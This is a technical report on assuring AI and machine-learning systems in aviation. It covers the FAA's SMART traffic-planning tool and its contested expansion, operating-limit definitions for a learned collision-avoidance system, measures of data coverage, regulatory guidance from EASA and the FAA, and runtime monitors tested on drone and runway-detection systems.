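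SMART applies machine learning to about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and the number of controllers on duty, to predict congestion and recommend new routes or departure times. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports that the FAA says SMART cannot take control of an aircraft, and that local managers can decline its suggestions.

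Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) describes an outage on the day SMART launched. A circuit failed at the FAA's facility in Philadelphia, and when staff tried to switch to a backup line, they found that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it. The FAA had to pause flights in the Northeast. SMART did not cause the outage, but a rare disruption like this suddenly changes both the traffic and the data available to a planning tool. The report also quotes the controllers' union, which had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART.

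On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART, its new AI tool. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports. They also wanted to know how SMART would perform in severe weather or during equipment outages, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. Some frontline staff had received only a few days' notice of the launch, or none, according to the letter quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers remained in charge.

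A few days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the system. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they wanted the auditors to check, among other things, whether the FAA had measurable standards for safety and reliability. The lawmakers also feared that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That word usually describes errors by generative models, which produce text or pictures, but Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive AI. A predictive model can still be wrong, for example by forecasting with confidence that a gap in a line of storms will stay open when it is about to close.

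The FAA continued to expand SMART, announcing on 10 November that the system would cover all 22 of the country's en route centres, which manage traffic between airports. Ryan (2026) describes the chain of approval in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington study the data and pass recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. By the FAA's count, SMART had by then contributed to 180 reroutes, which on average shortened the flight by 10 minutes and saved almost 80 gallons of fuel. Officials also said that phased testing, staff training and assessments had preceded the expansion.

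SMART reportedly saved about 30 hours of flying and up to 14,400 gallons of fuel. This is evidence that it helped on the rerouted flights, but it does not show how SMART handles rare disruption. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had gone wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3/180, or 1.7%. The bound is probably higher, because flights that avoid the same storm are not independent tests. If the 180 reroutes came from 20 separate weather situations, the bound would be about 3/20, or 15%.

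The average also doesn't show how individual flights did. If 179 flights saved 11 minutes each and one lost 169 minutes, the average saving would still be 10 minutes. The FAA counted flights that SMART helped to reroute, so the figure leaves out suggestions that staff rejected, which would be the most useful record of SMART's mistakes.

A short trial may not include a rare disruption. If a type of disruption affects one day in 100, and the days are independent, a 50-day trial has a 61% chance of containing none. The chance is still 40% over 90 days, and it takes about 300 days to reduce it to 5%. A 90-day trial that began on 21 September would also end on 20 December, before most of the winter and long before the summer thunderstorms.

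A national trial gathers varied experience faster than a regional one, but the expansion would also have exposed more flights to any weakness that the first trial had not revealed. The FAA could have gathered much of the same evidence by running SMART in the background at the other centres and comparing its suggestions with what staff did.

Three days after the expansion, on 13 November, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours and led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. According to the FAA's explanation, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a contractor's technician was trying to connect new equipment in Arkansas without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. He forced the change through, flooding a backup copper line, and then the whole network,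 with signals. The contractor, L3Harris Technologies, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router that a recent upgrade had made worse.

AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the outage because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Nothing in the published account contradicts this, so the timing of the outage is not evidence against SMART. The outage was an in-service failure of conventional equipment, much like the UK flight-planning failure in 2023.

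The five-hour halt in departures offers a good test of SMART. When departures resume after that long, aircraft and crews are in the wrong places and airlines all want their flights to leave at once. The FAA could replay that afternoon, give SMART only the information that was available at each moment, and check whether its recommendations would have eased the recovery or sent too many flights to the same airports. The FAA should also withhold some of the data streams, since an outage that disrupts traffic may cut them off too.

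Twenty-four House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" on 24 November. They asked which data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep traffic moving if it failed, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They wanted answers by 30 November. On 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave only partial answers, telling a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, as MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports. The FAA had expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period.

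Bedford said that the project had a safety officer and that airlines and others had asked to test the tool on more routes. When a member asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, he did not name any. As an example of what SMART might do, he described a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, so 19 flights to Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm.

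This is the kind of event that matters, but the claim needs a proper test. The FAA would have to show what SMART forecast before the storm sped up and count SMART's false alarms on days when similar storms did not.

The FAA's strongest argument is that SMART only gives advice and works separately from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart. A bad recommendation is therefore much more likely to cause delays or diversions than a collision, and an advisory tool does not need evidence that it fails no more than once in a billion hours. Several people can also reject a recommendation before it affects a flight, but they can catch mistakes only if they have other information. If they all look at the same SMART forecast, an error in it may get past all of them. The lawmakers have good reason to ask for benchmarks and for results from severe weather and outages. The FAA's public statements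 support a claim of useful savings but do not show how SMART behaves in unusual conditions.

False data could reach such tools too. On the day SMART launched, the Government Accountability Office published a report on gaps in how the FAA handles jamming and spoofing. If many aircraft reported false positions, a planning tool might predict congestion in the wrong place. The risk is plausible for any system that uses reported positions, but nobody has shown that it has affected SMART.

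### Advice to crews, radio calls and safety reports

Language models that advise pilots have failed in a simulated cockpit, where even the best one left steps undone in emergencies that the handbooks covered. The captain would find it harder to check advice about an event outside the handbooks because there is no correct procedure to compare it with. The danger is greatest when the advice sounds reasonable and the crew is busy. A wrong instruction about a fire or an engine could be catastrophic, so the crew needs either a checklist for the event or time to question the model.

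Speech-recognition systems turn radio calls into text for controllers or other software. At the MLEAP project's target of a 10% word error rate, a ten-word message has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. Emergencies make recognition harder because a pilot may be speaking quickly through an oxygen mask, with alarms in the background, and training data contain few such calls. Errors are harder to spot when the sentence still makes sense, as when "descend" replaces "ascend". The pilot's repetition of the instruction would help a controller catch such an error, but only if the controller listens to the radio instead of relying on the text.

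Airlines and regulators also use AI to sort safety reports, and it can misfile an unfamiliar event without anyone noticing. A classifier with a fixed list of categories might have filed early signs of the Heathrow fuel-ice problem under "engine fault", along with hundreds of reports of ordinary faults. The harm would come later, when another flight met the same hazard. Analysts can reduce this risk by reading the reports that fit no category well and a random sample of those that seem to fit.

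A weather model's bad forecast, or a fault missed by a system that predicts equipment failure, may not become apparent until the flight is under way. In flight control and collision avoidance, the system may have only seconds to respond.

### How the uses compare

The severity in this table is the worst credible result if the listed safeguard does not work.

| Use | What may be unfamiliar | How a failure would show | Severity | Who or what would catch it | Evidence of failure |
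|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing by camera | Markings, darkness, noisy images | The aircraft drifts from the centreline | Damage, possibly injuries | Pilot, runtime monitor | Demonstrated in simulation |
| Landing by camera | Night, fog, worn markings, parallel runways | A missing runway or a wrong position | Catastrophic near the ground | Pilot, radio landing aid, runtime monitor | Loss of accuracy at night demonstrated on real pictures; accidents plausible |
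| Traffic prediction | Sudden collapse or return of traffic | Wrong counts or arrival times | Overloaded controllers, delays | Controllers, simple baseline forecast | Plausible |
| AI control of traffic | Emergency descents, closed airspace, pilots who cannot comply | Late or conflicting instructions | Catastrophic | Human controller, collision-avoidance equipment | Plausible |
| Flow planning with SMART | Fast-moving storms, outages, recovery after a ground stop | Flights sent to closed or crowded areas | Mostly delays and diversions | FAA specialists, local managers, airlines | Plausible; no failure of SMART publicly confirmed |
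| Adaptive flight control | Faulty sensors, damage beyond the design limits | Oscillation or a wrong correction | Catastrophic | Pilot, limits on the controller, backup control law | Demonstrated in flight, including the 1967 X-15 accident |
| Collision avoidance | Faulty altitude reports, unusual traffic | A missing or wrong instruction | Catastrophic | Pilot, controller | Demonstrated in simulation, in prototypes |
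| Advice to crews | Events that no handbook covers | Plausible but wrong or incomplete advice | Up to catastrophic | Captain, checklist | Demonstrated in simulation, even on known emergencies |
| Speech recognition | Stressed voices, alarms, rare phrases | Wrong words in a believable sentence | Usually minor, serious if controllers rely on the text | Pilot's repetition, controller listening | Plausible |
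| Weather forecasting | Storms stronger than any in the training data | Wind or intensity too low | Delays, diversions, low fuel | Physics-based forecast, fuel reserves | Demonstrated in a test that removed strong storms |
| Maintenance prediction | New types of wear, new engines | No warning before a part fails | Depends on the part | Inspections, fixed replacement intervals | Plausible |
| Sorting safety reports | Hazards without a category | A new hazard filed as a familiar one | Indirect and delayed | Analysts who read unusual reports | Plausible |

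## Setting operating limits and showing that the data cover them

An airline can avoid some of these failures by not using a system where it performs badly. If a runway detector loses accuracy at night, for example, the airline can restrict it to daytime. The developer states such limits in the operational design domain (ODD) and must show that the training and test data cover the conditions inside it. Engineers can do this reasonably well for conditions they have listed, but if they miss one, there is no limit to enforce and no check of the data will reveal the omission.

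### Deriving the limits from the intended flight

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works through the process for PYCASX, an experimental system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. PYCASX imitates ACAS X and uses neural networks to compress the ACAS X decision tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. One part, VCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend, and another, HCAS, advises them to turn.

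The team first describes the intended operation: who will use the system, for what purpose, and what the pilot and the system each do in an encounter. EASA also expects a developer to describe situations outside the limits. The engineers use this description to list the conditions in which the whole system will operate, which EASA calls the operational domain. They then divide the system into functions, identify those that use machine learning, and write a separate operational design domain (ODD) for each learned component.

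The limits are listed in a table, where each row names a condition, gives its range and unit, and marks it as included or excluded. For a learned component, the engineers add the distribution they expect in the data and the sensor that supplies the value. The crew must not use the system in an excluded condition. Any condition missing from the table is assumed to be irrelevant, and the developer then has to check that assumption.

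PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system, has narrower limits than a buyer might expect. It works only between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, so it doesn't cover take-offs and landings at most airports. It covers encounters only with aeroplanes that broadcast their position by radio. The table also excludes "adverse conditions" in the weather without defining how much wind or ice counts, so a pilot could not tell exactly when to switch the system off.

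The networks' limits should follow from those of the whole system. Both networks look up to 60 seconds ahead, which explains two of their ranges:

| Limit for the whole system | Limit for the network | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 feet | Two aircraft closing vertically for 60 seconds cover 10,000 feet |
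| Each aircraft flies at up to 600 knots | Distance of up to 122,000 feet | Two aircraft flying head-on for 60 seconds cover about 121,500 feet |
| Altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 feet | None | Only the difference in altitude affects the advice |
| Pilot or remote pilot | Reaction time of 0 seconds | Assumption |
| Position from GPS | No GPS error | Assumption |

Tracing the limits this way shows what else has to change when one of them does. If the developer raised the speed limit to 700 knots, the distance range and the required radio range would also have to grow. The required radio range is 20 nautical miles, or about 121,500 feet.

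Both assumptions at the bottom of the table are doubtful. One sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier research did. But if a climb at 2,000 feet per minute starts five seconds late, the aircraft will be about 170 feet lower than planned, which is more than the 100 feet of vertical separation that defines a near-collision. A remote pilot's radio link would add to the delay. Werner and colleagues reason that only uncommon causes, such as solar storms, produce large GPS errors at high altitude. But spoofing is increasingly common, and a spoofed aircraft can report a false position within every range in the table.

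Some limits also depend on one another. In Europe, pilots generally may not fly by visual rules above about 19,500 feet. The PYCASX table has one row for flight rules and another for altitude, so read literally it includes a visual flight at 60,000 feet. It also includes an aeroplane flying at 50 knots at that height, which is far too slow to stay in the air. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express such dependencies, or conditions that involve time. A developer can write the dependencies as additional rules:

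if flight rules = visual, then altitude ≤ 19,500 feet

Software can then check the rules for contradictions. Without the rules, a coverage figure will include impossible flights as gaps in the data, and engineers may waste effort trying to fill those gaps.

Leaving out a relevant condition is more dangerous than including an impossible one. The MLEAP Consortium listed six conditions for a similar collision-avoidance network, while the table for HCAS has 18. The shorter list doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so the data could include helicopters, which manoeuvre differently. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which determines whether it can follow advice to turn. Werner and colleagues criticise MLEAP's list for lacking units, an omission that seems to have led them to misread its speeds. They give the maximum of 1,200 in feet per minute, which is about 12 knots, but MLEAP almost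 certainly meant feet per second, which is about 710 knots.

### Comparing the limits with the data

The ODD for VCAS lists 16 conditions, but the existing dataset records only the correct advice and four properties of each encounter. Several of the other conditions are constant and need no measurement, but flight rules vary, and the four recorded properties do not show whether the data include enough visual flights. Werner and colleagues also left the expected distribution blank for every condition that varies, because it depends on data that a developer has yet to collect. By their own assessment, the method fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. Their example is a good guide to specifying limits, but it does not test how well a real dataset covers them.

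Engineers can check a network that compresses a table by giving it every entry and comparing the answers, which they can't do for most learned systems. PYCASX uses a design called Safety Net, which combines the networks with small lookup tables so that together they reproduce the original table exactly. Checking every entry proves only that the copy matches the original. If the original was built on the assumption that pilots react instantly, the copy will reflect that assumption too. For a runway camera, there is no table of correct answers for every possible picture, so its developer has to argue from a sample.

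If a developer writes the limits to match the data already available, the data will cover them by definition, and a buyer will learn nothing from comparing the two. Werner and colleagues found EASA's guidance unclear on whether a developer may derive the ODD from collected data, and chose to derive it from the intended operation. A buyer should insist on the same approach, and can check by asking whether the developer wrote the limits before collecting the data.

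### Counting combinations of conditions

Suppose a developer describes landings with a runway camera by six conditions: light, visibility, rain or snowfall, runway surface, state of the markings, and crosswind. Each has five values. There are then 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, which is too many to test in flight. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as dusk with a snow-covered runway. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six conditions and 25 pairs of values for each choice, so

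number of pairs = 15 × 25 = 375

Each landing covers 15 pairs at once, and 25 well-chosen landings are enough to cover all 375. This is efficient, and it finds any failure that needs only two conditions, provided that the failure occurs every time they coincide. Failures that need three or more conditions can easily escape:

| Conditions that must coincide | Possible combinations of values | Share covered by the 25 landings |
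|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 100% |
| 3 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 4 | 9,375 | 4% |
| 5 | 18,750 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.16% |

The UK flight-planning system failed only when a plan combined six attributes, so a test that covered every pair of attributes could easily have missed the fault. A developer who reports "100% coverage" should therefore state whether it means every pair of conditions, every triple or larger combinations.

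A pair also counts as covered once the data contain a single example of it. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate for each pair is below 1% takes about 300 error-free landings per pair, or 7,500 well-chosen landings in all. Collecting these examples from ordinary flights takes many more landings. If 1% of landings are on snow, 5% are at dusk and the two are independent, an airline needs about 600,000 landings to collect 300 with both.

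The way engineers divide an input's range into bands can also hide gaps in the data. If they divide VCAS's range of altitude differences into five equal bands, the middle one runs from 2,000 feet below to 2,000 feet above. A dataset could fill that band with aircraft that pass 1,500 feet apart vertically and contain no near-collisions. The bands need to be narrowest where a small change in the input should change the advice.

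None of these methods can cover a condition that is missing from the list. Suppose the runway camera turns out to be sensitive to a seventh condition with five values, such as the type of runway light, which raises the number of combinations to 78,125. If every recorded landing used the same older type of light, even an archive containing all 15,625 original combinations would cover only a fifth of the new total, though its coverage report would still show 100%. The fuel-system ice that caused the Heathrow accident in 2008 was also a missing condition. Reviews by outside experts and searches of accident reports can lengthen the list and are worth the effort, but nobody can prove that the list is complete.

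### What MLEAP found about checking data and models

MLEAP looked for practical ways to check that data are complete and representative, two properties that developers often confuse. Data are complete if they include examples from every part of the ODD, and representative if those examples occur in the same proportions as in service. A single dataset can rarely have both properties. Suppose a model errs on 5% of landings on snow and 0.1% of others. In service, where 1% of landings are on snow, its average error rate is about 0.15%. On a test set split equally among five runway surfaces, including snow, it is about 1.1%. Both figures are correct, so the developer should report the error rate on each surface as well as the average.

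The consortium drew on more than 80 publications and tools and identified over 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. It tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation data, because a method that works on a small dataset may not work on a large one. The results were useful for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech, where the consortium tested the methods on embeddings (lists of numbers that each represent a recording).

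Even the useful methods gave only indirect evidence. MLEAP concludes that none of the methods it tested could isolate the effect of even some of the factors, and that all of them remain "fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis. It still dismissed few of them and found the overall results encouraging. An expert can therefore use such a tool to find suspicious gaps, but an applicant cannot use its score to prove that the data are complete.

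Such checks are hard to scale partly because of the number of dimensions. Six conditions with five values each make 15,625 cells, and a large archive can put examples in most of them. An embedding of 100 numbers, each classed only as high or low, makes 2¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10³⁰. Almost all would be empty in any dataset, so an engineer learns nothing from finding an empty one. Tools for images and speech have to group similar examples instead, and the groups may not correspond to anything a pilot would recognise as a condition.

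MLEAP recommends that engineers use the operational design domain (ODD) to decide what data to collect before training, then use the trained model's mistakes to find where the data are weak. If a runway detector often fails on wet concrete, they can add more pictures of wet concrete runways. Studying mistakes helps with rare events only if the test data contain enough of those events to reveal the mistakes.

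The consortium lists several common development errors that can harm a model's performance, including training for the wrong objective, splitting the data badly and choosing an unsuitable performance measure. It also distinguishes robustness to changes in individual pixels from robustness to changes in an object, a scene or a whole sequence of events. Success at one of these levels is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a detector may tolerate noise in every pixel and still fail when a lorry is parked across the runway markings.

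Robustness is also hard to prove mathematically for large networks. In a common type of network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. A network with 300 neurons, about the size of those used in early research on ACAS X, has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification software can rule out most of them in large groups when the network is small and has only a few inputs. Networks that process images are often thousands of times larger, so engineers can usually prove robustness only to very small changes in particular images.

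### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly want the same kinds of evidence but have taken opposite approaches. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, describes EASA as writing general guidance first and the FAA as learning from individual applications.

EASA's main guidance is Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance, for applicants to use until formal rules exist. A developer should define the operational design domain (ODD) and trace it to the limits of the whole system, check that the data are complete and correctly labelled, and test the model on independent data. The developer should also quantify how well the model generalises and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer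 doesn't degrade it. EASA expects experts to review the ODD for completeness.

The guidance covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that can act automatically under human oversight (Level 2). Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no learned components at grades A or B, and will accept only models trained offline on examples with known answers. A developer cannot claim a lower grade just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

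On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step towards binding rules. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without them (*EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

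In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, systems based on explicit rules, and Level 3, in which a person may be absent during the operation. A developer can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, as the drone-racing teams did, so including reinforcement learning does not mean accepting systems that learn in service.

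The FAA's 2024 roadmap calls frozen models "learned" AI and adaptive systems "learning" AI, and the agency's first approvals will cover only learned AI. The roadmap also recommends starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how well the data cover the valid input values. The behaviour to assess also includes what the model does outside its ODD. This is useful for rare events, because a model that gives no answer outside its limits is much safer than one that gives a confident wrong answer.

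A joint industry standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE in Europe and ARP6983 by SAE International in the United States, is the document most likely to align the two regulators. It had not been published by late October 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the responsible committee's page, still listed a draft in October, with a new target of 31 December.

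The 2025 draft covers only components up to grade C, and only models that are trained offline on examples with known answers and do not adapt. If the safety assessment requires a higher grade, the developer cannot use the standard. A later issue is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish a study in June 2027 on what that would require.

| Text | Status | What it covers | Learning in service |
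|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance, 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Not accepted at first; training takes place offline |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft for comment, 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, explicit rules and Level 3 | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
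| FAA roadmap | Strategy, 2024 | Individual applications, starting with low risk | Not in the first approvals |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft, October 2026 | Supervised offline learning up to grade C | Excluded |

The first standards therefore offer little help with the systems that developers most often recommend for unfamiliar events. An adaptive system such as Neural-Fly, which changes its coefficients in flight, would probably fall outside ED-324 even though its network is frozen. A general-purpose language model that advises a crew would probably fall outside it too, because most of its training does not use labelled examples of the task. In September 2026 EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI conference. A developer could apply for approval of either kind of system through an individual agreement with a regulator,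 but would have to justify much more of the method from scratch.

### Whether any learned flight function has been certified

The best-documented application is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial and classed it at grade D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the data and training process, and the test results.

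The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records how the applicant may show that the function meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as evidence that existing processes can certify learned functions. The agreement is progress because it settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but it does not certify a finished product.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work says the industry is already exploring AI in aircraft, but names no approved product. Neither source identifies a learned flight function that has completed certification. SMART is in service, but it advises traffic planners on the ground and does not fly or navigate an aircraft.

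A supplier that describes a product as "certified" should be able to name the approval, the software version it covers and its limits. An issue paper, a research partnership with EASA or a claim to follow a draft standard is weaker evidence than an approval. Even a full certificate for a function like Recommended Cruise Level would prove little about how it handles unusual events, because a poor suggestion from it would normally waste fuel rather than endanger the aircraft.

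### Whether anyone can verify EASA's objectives

Critics object that no applicant can demonstrate that it meets some of EASA's objectives. Werner and colleagues cite other research that found problems with certain objectives, and they report further gaps and ambiguities that they found themselves. The objection is most convincing for completeness, because experts can show that an ODD is incomplete by naming a missing condition, but they can't show that it is complete just because they haven't found one. MLEAP's results are consistent with this, since two years of work produced useful aids for expert judgement but no direct measurement of completeness.

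The generalisation objective has a similar difficulty. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that applicants typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis to show that the model "will not fail under new inputs". No finite test can establish that, and generalisation bounds no longer hold when the data in operation are distributed differently from the training data. An applicant who meets the objective for ordinary flights may therefore have shown nothing about how the model will behave in an unfamiliar event.

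EASA reasonably does not rely on evidence about the model alone. It asks for reliable performance only within the declared limits, monitoring to detect when conditions or performance change, and a realistic role for people. It accepts that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. For example, an AI tool that marks possible damage in photographs of an aircraft may not need formal qualification if an inspector examines every photograph anyway. It does need qualification if the inspector looks only at the marked photographs, because nobody would notice damage that the tool had missed.

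The reply is strongest for components at grades C and D, whose failure targets are loose enough to check in service. Operating limits keep the system out of conditions known to cause problems, and a mistake that occurs despite them should not destroy the aircraft.

The case for relying on operating limits is much weaker for a camera that guides an aircraft through the last seconds of a landing, or for a network that replaces the collision-avoidance tables, because a wrong answer could kill people before anyone corrected it. Operating limits and the monitors that enforce them also miss any condition missing from the list they are based on. A monitor that checks light, visibility and crosswind will indicate normal conditions if the danger comes from something else. The present exclusion of grades A and B is therefore consistent with the evidence, and a developer who wants it lifted would have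 to show that another part of the aircraft can handle the conditions missing from the list.

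## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over safely

Operating limits protect an aircraft only if a runtime monitor detects in time that the aircraft has left them and a fallback can then take over. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a fixed procedure or a pilot. Some monitors check the stated limits, some measure how much an input differs from the training data, and others check the model's outputs. All of them have to find a few dangerous inputs among a huge number of harmless ones, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

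### Checks on the operating limits

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the operational design domain (ODD). If a detector is designed for heights of 20 to 50 metres, the monitor rejects its output at 60 metres. Dario and colleagues point out that most such monitors use explicit rules, which engineers can verify and could get certified. These monitors usually need sensors other than the camera, because a picture alone may not show the aircraft's height or speed.

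A monitor cannot check a condition that no sensor measures. The landing experiment by Dario and colleagues, for example, assumed clear daylight without fog or rain, but its data contained no weather records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. This kind of monitor also cannot detect mistakes that the model makes inside its limits, or dangers that nobody listed.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

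An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how far an input lies from the training data. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many to compare directly, so engineers first reduce it to a few properties. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) uses brightness, saturation, entropy (a substitute for contrast) and the share of the picture that consists of edges.

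The Mahalanobis distance d combines such properties into one score:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of properties of the new picture and μ is their average in the training data. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. With only two properties, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the distances from the two averages in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the properties.

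Suppose brightness and contrast have a correlation of 0.9 in the training pictures. A picture two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of about 2.1, which is not unusual. An equally bright picture two standard deviations below average in contrast has a distance of about 8.9. Separate limits on brightness and contrast would treat the two pictures alike. The distance can therefore reveal a new combination of familiar values, as long as the chosen properties reflect it.

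A lorry on the runway barely changes a picture's average brightness or contrast, so the score would probably miss it. Cima and colleagues note that if the reduced data do not fit the expected distribution, neither do the original pictures, but the original pictures may not fit even when the reduced data do. The formula also treats the training data as a single cluster around one average. If the data consist of bright days and dark nights, a dusk picture unlike either may be close to the average and get a typical score.

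Other scores use the model's own outputs. A network that classifies objects first calculates a number v for each class, then usually converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ)/(e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ))

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, and the monitor rejects the answer if this score is too low. If the numbers for "helicopter", "aeroplane" and "background" are 4, 1 and 0, the network gives "helicopter" a probability of 94%. But the three probabilities must add up to 100% even if the object is a hot-air balloon, and the network can still assign most of that to one wrong class.

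The alternative "energy" score uses the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, information that is lost in the conversion to probabilities. The numbers 14, 11 and 10 also give 94%, but the logarithm is 14.1 instead of 4.1. A low value can mean that no known class scored highly for the picture.

According to Cima and colleagues, a stated probability is trustworthy if it matches how often the system is right, so about 30% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong. Engineers can check this match on familiar data, but it need not hold for unfamiliar inputs, so the stated probability is least dependable when a crew would need it most.

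### Checks on the answers

A monitor can also check whether an answer is plausible. A detected runway should have a realistic shape, not jump across the picture between frames, and lie roughly where satellite navigation puts it. Cima and colleagues show a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed a helicopter whose rotor rests on a part shaped much like a cone. A size rule could reject a helicopter less than a metre tall, but only if the system also had the object's distance.

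Such checks miss plausible wrong answers. If the model marks a parallel runway instead of the correct one, the box still has the right shape and moves smoothly from frame to frame. If the model overlooks a person on a landing pad, there is no box to check. Comparison with an independent sensor is the most useful check for a runway because the runway's position is in a database, but there is no such database for people's positions.

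### The German Aerospace Center's flight test

Torens and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, tested monitors on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people at the landing site, so that the aircraft could abandon the landing if the network found any. The drone had to fly at a height of 20 to 50 metres and a speed of up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and stay inside set areas of the airfield. A software switch treated the network's answers as trustworthy only if checks on these limits and on the image's properties found no problems.

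In October 2022 the team flew the drone 12 times, with mannequins in place of people on all but the first flight. Six flights deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. From 6,993 recorded pictures, the researchers chose 587 at random and labelled them by hand. They calculated the results afterwards:

| Pictures | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
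|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Only those inside the limits | 96% | 87% |

The limits clearly separated conditions in which the detector worked well from those in which it did not. However, the improvement depends on the mix of flights, and an operator who rarely left the limits would gain much less. The limits also came from the training data and the engineers' judgement, and the test included no condition the team had not anticipated.

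Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. An air taxi must also descend through the last 20 metres, where its detector would be outside those limits. At two metres per second, this takes ten seconds, long enough for somebody to walk onto the pad. The system would need another way to detect people during that part of the landing.

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, whereas it never fell below 0.10 on the flights inside the limits. A threshold between those two values would have caught this blur every time. The test covered only one severe fault, but it shows that the choice of properties matters a great deal, because the other three would have missed it.

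### Three monitors for landing by camera

In April 2026 Dario and colleagues compared monitors on runway detection. They trained a small detector on synthetic pictures from the LARD dataset, keeping only the 64% of the original training pictures that lay inside the limits. The main test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them, partly because the team counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 0.7.

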